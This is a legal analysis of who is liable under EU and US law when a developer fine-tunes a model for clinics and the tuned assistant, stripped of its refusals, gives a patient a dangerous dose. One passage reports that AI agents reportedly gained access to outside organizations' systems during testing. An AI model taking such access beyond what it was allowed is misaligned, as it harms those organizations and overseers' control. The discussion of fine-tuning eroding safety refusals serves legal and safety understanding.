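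The argument is weaker for an assistant. The preamble's examples of information include e-books and media files, which somebody wrote or recorded in advance. An assistant instead generates each answer by running software, which, according to the preamble, can cause damage "through its execution".

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning. Patients could probably expect a clinic's assistant not to name a dose without checking their records. The developer might argue that it sold general software not meant to give medical advice, but that argument would be hard to sustain if it knew its customer ran clinics.

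Warnings count for less here than under negligence. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A clear notice at upload that fine-tuning can weaken refusals would therefore not defeat the patient's claim, though it could still matter when the two companies argue over who should bear the cost.

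The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Tuned models differ from one another, so the fact that one customer's assistant is dangerous is weak evidence that another's is. But every customer starts from the same base model. If a court found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the base model's refusals too easily, people injured by other customers' assistants could try to rely on that finding.

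### Control does not depend on seeing the data

Under Article 4, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it made, or presents it as their own by putting their name on it. The clinics had the assistant made and offer it to patients under their name, so they would probably count as its manufacturer. The developer made the model, which is a component of the assistant. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made that product defective.

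Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer. This may not relieve the developer of liability, because Article 4(5) defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it performs the modification, authorizes or consents to someone else's, or can supply software updates. The definition does not depend on what the manufacturer could see.

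In the clinic case, the developer modified the model on its own machines and still serves the tuned version. The fine-tuning was therefore within its control, even though it promised not to read the messages.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defense if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, within the manufacturer's control. Arguing that the tuned model was a new product would not help the developer either. The model had already lost its refusal behavior when training ended, so the developer would have supplied a product that was defective from the start.

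The same definition could cover a developer whose model runs on Amazon's Bedrock. The developer authorizes customers to fine-tune its model there, so it could have legal control over a tuned model that it can't inspect or test. This seems harsh, though the developer could protect itself by requiring Amazon to test each tuned model before a customer uses it. Amazon runs the training, so a court might treat it as a manufacturer too.

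If the developer is based outside Europe, as many are, the patient can also claim against the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires most foreign providers of general models to appoint such a representative, who might face claims like hers.

### Released weights

If the clinics had instead downloaded a model and fine-tuned it on their own machines, the developer would have control only if it had authorized or consented to the change, or could supply updates.

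A license that lets anyone modify a model looks like consent to those modifications. Some developers go further, as Meta did when it encouraged companies to fine-tune Llama 2. But the European Union also explains in the preamble that a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's component "merely by providing for the technical possibility" of adding it, or by failing to prohibit it. That passage concerns added components rather than modifications, and an express license does more than make modification technically possible. Still, a court might hesitate to find that a license granted to millions of strangers gives the developer control over what each of them does.

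The rule on updates is also unclear. A developer can publish a corrected model but cannot install it on the clinics' machines. Even if the clinics downloaded it, they would have to repeat their fine-tuning, which might remove the refusals again.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that published a model for research would normally be exempt. If the clinics built that model into their assistant, they could be liable for its defects even though the university was not. A company that releases weights to promote its business probably could not use the exemption, because commercial supply can be free of charge.

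If the fine-tuning happened outside the developer's control, the patient could still argue that the base model was defective when the developer released it, because its refusals would fail under ordinary use. The developer would reply that the base model had refused her question. Experts could test her claim by fine-tuning the base model on harmless files from other businesses, but a court would still have to decide how robust the public could expect the refusals to be.

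### When fine-tuning is a substantial modification

For released weights, much may depend on whether the clinics' fine-tuning was a "substantial modification". If product safety law sets a threshold, a court has to use it. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
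- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one, or increases the risk.

The clinics' fine-tuning meets the second condition if it made the model more likely to give patients dangerous doses. It is less clear that the fine-tuning meets the first, because a developer that encourages fine-tuning and follows the research should have foreseen that refusals might weaken. If the developer's risk assessment covered that possibility, the change may not be substantial, in which case modifying the model would not make the clinics manufacturers.

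Oddly, this would make it harder for a developer that assessed the risks carefully to treat its customer as the new manufacturer than for one that overlooked them. The preamble's looser test, which requires only a change in the product's risk profile, would avoid this problem, but a preamble cannot override the wording of an article. The difference may not matter much in the clinic case, because the clinics offer the assistant under their own name and so probably already count as its manufacturer.

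The AI Act has a separate rule for systems it classes as high-risk, which could include this assistant if it counts as a medical device. Under *Recital 128*, such a system is treated as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance with the Act. An exception covers systems that continue to learn in ways their provider determined and assessed in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so courts may have better guidance by the time a case like the patient's reaches them.

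### The developer's other defenses

A manufacturer has to prove any defense it relies on. The developer might argue that only the clinics placed the assistant on the market, but it supplied the tuned model to them commercially, which probably counts as placing a component on the market. It might also argue that privacy law kept it from reading the messages, but Article 11(1)(d) covers only defects that result from making the product comply with the law, and no law required the assistant to name doses.

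Article 11(1)(e) protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective. The European Union explains that it refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what a particular company knew, so a developer does not meet it merely because it could not see the data. The relevant period also includes the time when the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts a model therefore has to keep up with research for as long as it serves the model.

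Researchers have shown since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and anyone could have discovered this defect by asking the tuned model about doses. The developer's best reply is that a model can fail on countless questions and no known test covers them all. A court might accept this for a bizarre failure, but it would be less likely to accept it here, because users would obviously ask a clinic's assistant about medicine, and a defect can be discoverable even if it is expensive to find.

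The answer may also depend on the country, since member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defense. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany will allow it except for genetically engineered products.

Article 11(1)(f) fits private fine-tuning better. Under it, the maker of a defective component is not liable if the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer could argue that 5,000 messages with the replies the clinics wanted are instructions in the ordinary sense, since they show the model what to write.

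The clinics could argue that they asked for help with correspondence and never told the developer to remove a refusal. They supplied the examples, but the developer chose the training method. If replaying stored safety examples, as Alssum and colleagues did, would have prevented the injury, the defect is hard to attribute to the data alone.

The developer may do better by arguing that the clinics' design of the assistant caused the defect. This defense would be strong if the clinics told the developer that a nurse would check every reply, then sent replies directly to patients. It would be much weaker if the developer knew that patients would receive the replies directly, and unavailable if the court treated the developer as a manufacturer of the whole assistant, not just of a component.

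### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that fine-tuning caused the defect, or how much of the defect came from the messages rather than the training method. To claim against the developer as the maker of a component, she would also have to prove that the tuned model was defective. Comparing it with the base model could help her do so, but such comparisons would matter more when the developer and the clinics divided the cost.

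Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The order could cover the tuned model's test results, the training settings and any complaints from other patients. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them, and it must consider the interests of third parties.

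That protection matters for the messages, which concern thousands of other patients. The developer holds the file, so a court could find that the file is at the developer's disposal even though the developer's staff have promised not to open it. The court could allow only an independent expert to see the file, or decide that testing the tuned model would make the file unnecessary.

The patient would be better off suing both companies, because the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If she sued only the developer, a court in some countries might be unable to make the clinics produce their conversation logs. According to the preamble, defendants may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence they already have. The preamble does not clearly require them to run new experiments, such as putting her question to both the base model and the tuned model.

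If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This discourages companies from hiding bad test results, but a developer that never tested has no results to disclose, and the Directive does not require it to create any. A missing record helps the patient establish a defect only if some other safety law required the developer to keep it.

Article 10 contains several other presumptions:

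- **Breach of safety law.** The court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- **Obvious malfunction.** It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and a fluent but dangerous answer is much less obvious.
- **Typical damage.** Once the patient has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
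- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The last of these applies well to AI. The preamble names machine learning as a source of complexity and says that a claimant does not have to explain how the system works. If experts found that only the tuned model answered her question with a dose, she could probably show that a defect was likely. The defendants could still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the dose was correct for most patients and that the assistant had asked about her condition.

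This rule may be easier for claimants to use in some countries than in others. Reed Smith notes that draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive does not clearly allow this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

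### Who pays in the end

If both companies are liable to the patient, Article 12 makes their liability joint and several. Under Article 13, the developer cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the clinics failed to test the assistant. Her own carelessness could reduce the award, for instance if she ignored a clear message to confirm every dose with a nurse.

Article 15 prevents either company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to her, but the Directive does not generally ban indemnities between companies. Once the developer has paid, national law determines what it can recover from the clinics. A large developer could therefore pass the cost to a small customer, unless national rules on unfair contract terms prevent it.

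Under the Directive, a company that builds software into its product can agree not to recover damages from the software's maker if that maker has fewer than 50 employees and annual revenue or assets of no more than €10 million. A small developer could use this rule to protect itself against claims from the clinics, but it would still be liable to the patient. The Directive offers no matching protection to small customers of large developers.

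The patient generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, though a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. A developer that deletes a tuned model before the claim expires may destroy evidence it needs for its defense.

### The AI Act's one-third test

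The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how the model works. Regulators enforce these duties by demanding information and imposing fines, but the Act does not itself entitle an injured patient to compensation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after someone other than the provider fine-tunes the model.

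The European Commission tried to fill that gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale danger from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

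For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate the number of operations in training as

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters (the weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose the clinics' messages contain 1.5 million tokens and the training passes over them five times, which makes 7.5 million. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the clinics' fine-tuning takes

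$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 7.5 \times 10^{6} = 4.5 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or some 740,000 times as much as the clinics used.

Customers often cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model. In those cases, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead, which depends on whether the model is in the Act's systemic-risk class.

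| Original model | Threshold in operations | Compared with the clinics' fine-tuning | Messages needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 10²⁵ operations, or unknown and in the systemic-risk class | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 740,000 times as much | 3.7 billion |
| Unknown and outside that class | 3.3 × 10²² | 7,400 times as much | 37 million |

Hardly any business could cross these thresholds by fine-tuning a large model on its correspondence. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds that companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The test spares small companies paperwork, but it is nearly useless for detecting when a model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

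A test based on changes in behavior would fit the problem better but would be difficult to write. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in work for the Commission's research center, describe how hard it is to decide how much a model's behavior must change before it counts as a new model. They recommend experiments to find out how well measures such as computation and data use predict those changes.

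Below the threshold, the clinics would normally be the provider of the assistant but not of the model inside it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that the original developer keeps its duties for the model when a customer does only modest fine-tuning. Whether those duties cover the tuned version depends on who counts as having modified it. The European Commission treats later development by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It adds in a footnote that when a customer fine-tunes through a developer's online service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

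In the clinic case, the developer controls the weights, so regulators could treat the tuned model as another version of the developer's model. The developer would then have to keep the model's documentation up to date and, for the most advanced models, continue to assess systemic risks. If the developer had released the weights instead, the clinics would be the modifiers, but their tuning would fall far below the threshold, so nobody would have the Act's model-level duties for the change itself.

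Neither result would help the patient much, because one wrong dose is not a systemic risk. The duties for high-risk systems would help her more, since breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by separate safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the patient would have to rely on other safety rules, such as existing medical device law.

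The thresholds could also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review a compute threshold this year. If the Commission changed the 10²⁵ figure, the fallback threshold for the most advanced models would change too.

### Why the two laws can give different answers

The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. A court could therefore find that the clinics' fine-tuning was a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive, even though it used a tiny fraction of the computation that would make them providers under the AI Act.

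Hacker and Holweg want to remove this difference through a "one-to-one mapping", under which every new provider under the AI Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Directive, and vice versa, so companies would need to answer the question only once. Under the Commission's threshold, however, almost no customer would become a manufacturer by fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg's proposed consequence scanning would avoid this, because the clinics might qualify as manufacturers if they had made the model more dangerous.

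Their reading works best for released weights, where the customer changes the model outside the developer's control. It fits the clinic case less well because the developer performed the modification. Even if the clinics' messages changed the model substantially, Article 8(2) would not make the clinics the new manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg's broader principle, that the developer should not be responsible for risks arising solely from the customer's use, is more generous to developers than the Directive's definition of control.

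### Harms the Directive leaves out

Article 6 covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, except property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Only individuals can claim, so the clinics could not use the Directive to seek compensation for the business they lost after the accident.

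Fine-tuning can cause several harms that do not qualify by themselves, and the preamble lists purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination among them. If the assistant had revealed another patient's diagnosis, as experiments in *Privacy Collapse* suggest a tuned model might, that patient would have to claim under data protection law. Someone falsely accused of a crime by a tuned model would also need another legal basis, unless the accusation caused a recognized psychological injury.

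National negligence law can cover some of these gaps, because Article 2 preserves claims that do not depend on a defective product. The patient could sue the clinics for breaching their duty of care and the developer for selling fine-tuning without testing the result. Negligence claims could also cover a careless university that released a model for free, or a product that reached the market before the new rules applied.

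The disadvantage is that she would have to prove fault, usually without the help of Articles 9 and 10. In a country with limited disclosure, she might never learn what tests the developer ran. Liability would also depend more on what the developer could see. The developer's promise not to read the messages might make it reasonable not to screen them, but it would not excuse a failure to test the tuned model.

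### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

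In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which the manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

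Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, opposed new rules, saying the EU already had a full rulebook in the Act, parts of which had yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin that month. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen repeatedly said the Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents.

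The issue had become more urgent after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organizations' systems during testing, which the Commission was looking into. Unlike private fine-tuning, these incidents involved models that their developers were still testing. The Product Liability Directive applies only once a product has reached the market or entered service, so it may not cover harm that a model causes during testing. A new act could cover such harm.

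Under the new law, software will be a product just as a charger is, so van Sparrentak's comparison already holds for an injury like the patient's. Kokalari's reply is less convincing for harms that the Directive leaves out. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but it does not compensate people when a tuned model's output reveals their private records or falsely accuses them of a crime. They may have a claim under data protection or national law, but they would have to bring it without the easier rules of proof that the Commission proposed and then withdrew.

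## Who is liable under American law?

The patient would probably have a good claim against the clinics and a reasonable one against the developer. Both claims would depend mostly on state law, because Congress has passed no general statute on AI liability. Never having seen the data would do little to protect a developer that hosts the fine-tuning, since most of the relevant rules concern what the developer could have foreseen and prevented.

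The claim against the clinics is simpler. They owe their patients reasonable care, and a jury could find it careless to let software answer questions about medicines without thorough testing or a nurse to check the replies. The claim against the developer takes more steps, and the leading cases do not concern a customer's fine-tuning data, so a court would have to reason by analogy.

### The case against Character.AI and Google

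The closest ruling comes from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had once worked. She alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google and that Google later supplied the computing power to run it. Google's alleged role resembles that of the clinics' developer, which supplied the technology behind another company's chatbot.

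In May 2025, the judge let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the order did not find anyone liable. Google strongly disagreed with the order, and in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson denied that the company had made any part of the app. The law professor Eric Goldman also criticized the order on his blog, writing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the heartbreaking facts and the new technology had flummoxed the judge.

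No jury or appeals court reviewed the order. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January to settle and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reports that the court papers did not disclose the terms. Other judges may find the order's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

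Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes another similar suit, a product liability claim over Google's Gemini on school laptops. Google itself offered that model to schools, so the case may not clarify much about liability for customers' fine-tuning data.

### Whether the assistant is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that a mushroom encyclopedia was not a product, although two readers who relied on it had become critically ill. The developer would argue that a sentence naming a dose is no different from a mistaken entry in that book.

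The Florida District Court treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. It cited an earlier Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the information it displayed.

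The patient would therefore have a stronger claim over the missing refusal than over the wrong dose. Developers decide which questions a model should refuse, much as an app's designers decide whether to check users' ages. But a refusal is also text the model produces, and some judges may not treat its absence as a design defect when the harm came from what the model wrote.

The developer could also argue that fine-tuning a model on one customer's file is a service. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, excludes services from its definition of a product. If a court agreed, the patient would have to prove negligence.

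Free speech is another possible defense. The defendants in Garcia's case argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. The judge declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The case settled before the court decided the question.

### Whether the developer owed the patient a duty

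To prove negligence, the patient would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, even though they had never dealt with each other. Under the Florida rule in Garcia's case, a company owes a duty if its activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and it can control that risk. Garcia met this test by alleging that the defendants knew of the app's dangers and released it anyway.

Developers that sell fine-tuning have known since 2023 that it can weaken a model's refusals. A developer that also hosts the tuned model can test it, filter its answers or withdraw it. If the developer has promised not to read messages exchanged with the model, it loses one means of control but keeps the others. A developer that released its model's weights, or whose model runs inside Amazon's Bedrock, can argue more strongly that it could not control what happened after the customer trained the model.

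### The rule for makers of components

If the assistant is the finished product, the model inside it is a component. Under section 5 of the Restatement, which the Florida District Court applied through an earlier Florida case, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

- **Defective component.** The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
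- **Substantial participation.** The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

The judge found Garcia's allegations about Google's technology and cloud services enough to let this claim proceed. Garcia said that Character.AI could not have existed without the chips Google provided. The judge contrasted this with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration alone did not amount to substantial participation in the design of the car.

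A developer that hosts fine-tuning supplies computing power too, but it also trains the model for the customer's own purpose. Under the Restatement's commentary, however, technical services or advice about a component do not by themselves count as substantial participation. If the clinics uploaded their file to an automated service and built the rest of the assistant alone, the developer could argue that it had no part in the design. That would be much harder if its engineers had helped the clinics choose the examples or write the assistant's instructions, so on this question the developer does benefit from keeping its distance from the customer's data.

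If the tuned model, a component of the assistant, was already defective when the developer supplied it, the patient could rely on that defect without showing that the developer took any part in designing the assistant.

Under the order, Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. This protects a company whose published research others copy, but it is less clear that the same reasoning protects a developer that releases weights, because its customers build the developer's actual model into their products.

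### Designing for changes that customers will make

In the most useful precedent on modified products, an Ohio company called Welch Sand & Gravel bought a used front-end loader at auction. Seventeen months later, the loader caught fire and destroyed a maintenance shed. Someone who was never identified had connected a 12-volt wiring harness to its 24-volt power source. The manufacturer, Trojan, had always shipped its loaders with 24-volt harnesses, and a trial court ruled in its favor without a trial.

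In *Welch Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. O & K Trojan, Inc.* (1995), the Ohio Court of Appeals sent the claims against Trojan back for trial without deciding whether the company was liable. Everyone agreed that the change to the loader was a misuse, but failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Trojan's own engineer admitted that the company could have anticipated someone installing a 12-volt radio, and that no circuit breaker protected the wiring if they used the wrong harness. The court held that a jury should consider whether the change was foreseeable and whether a fuse, a circuit breaker or another feasible design could have prevented the fire.

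The same reasoning would help the patient, because fine-tuning is a change that the developer invites and carries out itself. Under *Section 2307.75* of the Ohio Revised Code, a court compares a design's benefits with its foreseeable risks, including the risks of reasonably foreseeable modifications. It makes the comparison as of the time the product left the manufacturer's control. This test is hard to apply to a hosted model, which never leaves the developer's control, though a court might use the date the clinics first received access to the tuned version.

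She would still have to connect the change to her injury. Porter Wright's *Plaintiffs filing suit for design defects or inadequate warnings may carry burden* describes *Butts v. OMG*, a 2015 federal appeals court decision under Ohio law. The injured person had to prove that the injury was reasonably foreseeable to the manufacturer, even if it happened during normal use and there seemed to be no other explanation.

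The developer's best argument under Ohio law is probably that most of the research concerns other kinds of requests and that the developer had seen nothing in this file to suggest a problem with doses. The argument would be weaker if the developer knew that its customer ran clinics.

The patient would also need to show that a safer design was technically feasible at the time. She could point to the replay of stored safety examples, which worked well in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments did not include medical questions. Her expert could test the method on the clinics' messages, using stored refusals about medicines as the safety examples.

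A developer could still be liable even if its model passed the usual safety tests. Trojan had followed the Society of Automotive Engineers' standards for its circuits, but the Ohio Court of Appeals held that this did not conclusively defeat the design claim.

### Whether the clinics' data broke the chain of causation

The developer might reply that the clinics' data was the real cause. In the earlier Ohio case *Temple v. Wean United*, the defendants were not held liable for an injury from an industrial press. According to LexPlug's *Temple v. Wean United, Inc*, the press had no original defect, and the employer's alteration was the sole responsible cause.

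In the loader case, Trojan cited later decisions of this kind to argue that a manufacturer is never liable after a substantial change. The court disagreed. Those decisions protect a manufacturer from strict liability for the change alone, but it can still be liable if the change was foreseeable, a feasible design would reasonably have prevented the harm, and its failure to use that design caused the harm.

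Fine-tuning by the developer also differs from an alteration that an employer makes in its own factory, because the developer itself changed the weights, using messages the clinics supplied. Ohio law treats a company in the business of rebuilding products as a manufacturer, and a developer that retrains models for paying customers may be such a company. To prove that the clinics' data was the sole cause, the developer would have to show that its own choice of training method made no difference.

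### Warnings to the clinics

Trojan had warned against modifications that might make its loader unsafe. The warning appeared in a delivery inspection report for the first owner in 1981, five years before Welch bought the machine. The Ohio Court of Appeals thought a jury should decide whether the warning was likely to reach later users, and said that an operator's manual would have been a better place for it. Likewise, clinics could easily miss a warning in a developer's research paper or deep in its technical documentation, but would be far less likely to miss one on the page where they upload the file.

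The patient would also have to show that the clinics would have read a proper warning and responded by testing the assistant, adding a nurse's review or keeping the assistant away from patients. Under the Florida law in Garcia's case, a warning claim fails if the warning's intended recipient would not have read it or already knew the danger.

Suppliers do not have to warn professionals about dangers that people in their trade should already know. The California Supreme Court applied this "sophisticated user" rule in 2008 to a certified air-conditioning technician who said nobody had warned him that heating a refrigerant could produce toxic gas. The test was what trained technicians could be expected to know, whether or not he knew it himself.

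A developer could use this rule against a customer with its own AI engineers. The clinics are experts in medicine, so they know that a wrong dose is dangerous, but people in their trade do not generally know that training a model on ordinary correspondence can make it stop refusing a request. The rule is a defense to a claim about warnings and would not excuse a defective design. It also does not depend on whether the developer saw the messages.

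### Building to the customer's specifications

A manufacturer that follows a customer's design is generally not negligent unless the design is so obviously dangerous that a competent manufacturer would have noticed. A workshop that makes a bracket from an engineer's drawing, for example, can usually trust the engineer to have calculated the load.

This doctrine seems the most favorable of these to a developer that has not seen the data. The developer could argue that it trained the model on examples the clinics chose, and that even someone who read them would have seen no obvious danger.

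But a drawing describes the finished bracket, while the messages only show how staff answered particular patients. The clinics never specified that the model should stop refusing other questions, and the developer chose the base model and the training method. Courts might also hesitate to allow this defense for a manufacturer that had agreed not to look at the design, and some reject it in strict liability cases.

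### Deliberate ignorance

Some claims require proof that the defendant actually knew of the wrongdoing. The judge in Garcia's case explained that a company is liable for aiding and abetting only if it had this knowledge and gave substantial assistance. Carelessly or even recklessly failing to know is not enough, and neither is providing routine business services. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models and that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI.

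The clinics' developer knew that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it did not know that this assistant was dangerous. It would therefore have a good defense to a claim that it knowingly helped the clinics harm their patients.

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court set two conditions for "willful blindness". The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately avoid learning of it.

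A promise not to read patients' messages would rarely meet both conditions. If about one fine-tuning job in 200 produces a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to think that any given job probably will. It also has a genuine reason for the promise, to protect patients' privacy. This would change if an automatic screen had given the file a very high risk score and the developer had then canceled its usual test to avoid a bad result.

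The patient does not need to prove willful blindness for an ordinary negligence claim, because a company can be negligent about dangers it should have discovered. Proving it could still help her win punitive damages.

### When the clinics cannot pay

American states differ widely on what happens when one of two negligent companies has no money. Suppose the patient's $1 million loss consists of $750,000 in medical costs and lost income and $250,000 in pain and suffering. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer and 80% to the clinics, which are bankrupt and uninsured.

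| State | General rule in a negligence case | The developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Each defendant pays only its own share | $200,000 |
| Ohio | A defendant with half the fault or less pays only its own share | $200,000 |
| California | Each defendant can owe all the financial loss, but only its own share of the pain and suffering | $800,000 |

The patient could collect the full $1 million from the developer under the European directive, but only $200,000 in Florida or Ohio. American law is therefore much more favorable to developers than the rules on duty and design might suggest.

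AI companies can go bankrupt too. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October and is looking for a buyer. Someone with a new claim against it would have good reason to look for a supplier that could still pay.

### California's law and its vetoed bill

California's AB 316, a narrow law on AI and liability, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, so it covers both the developer and the clinics. Neither could defend itself by arguing that the assistant had caused the harm autonomously.

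Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still make the more important arguments by presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could therefore blame the clinics' data, and the clinics could blame the developer's training. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters said the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

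SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have dealt with fine-tuning more directly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned copy remained a "derivative" of the original model unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing catastrophic harm.

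The clinics' fine-tuning, at 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, would have used less than one six-millionth of that amount, so the developer would have kept its duties for the tuned model even if it had not seen the data. But the bill covered only disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, so it would not have helped this patient. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, as the clinics' assistant does.

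### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a national liability law, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It had not advanced beyond its introduction by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill would let injured people sue developers in federal court for negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. A developer would be liable on the last of these claims even if it had taken all possible care.

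The bill would exempt developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a customer's "substantial modification". This means a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design, and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated.

The clinics' fine-tuning would not count as a substantial modification, because the developer sold it to them. The definition would also make it hard for a developer that releases weights to protect itself by forbidding medical fine-tuning in the license. If the developer could reasonably anticipate that people would ignore the ban, their changes would not count as substantial modifications either.

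The bill's definition of a product's design expressly includes fine-tuning, the choice of training data and unexpected behavior in the product. The developer's ignorance of the messages would therefore not be a defense to strict liability. It could matter to a claim about warnings, because the patient would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

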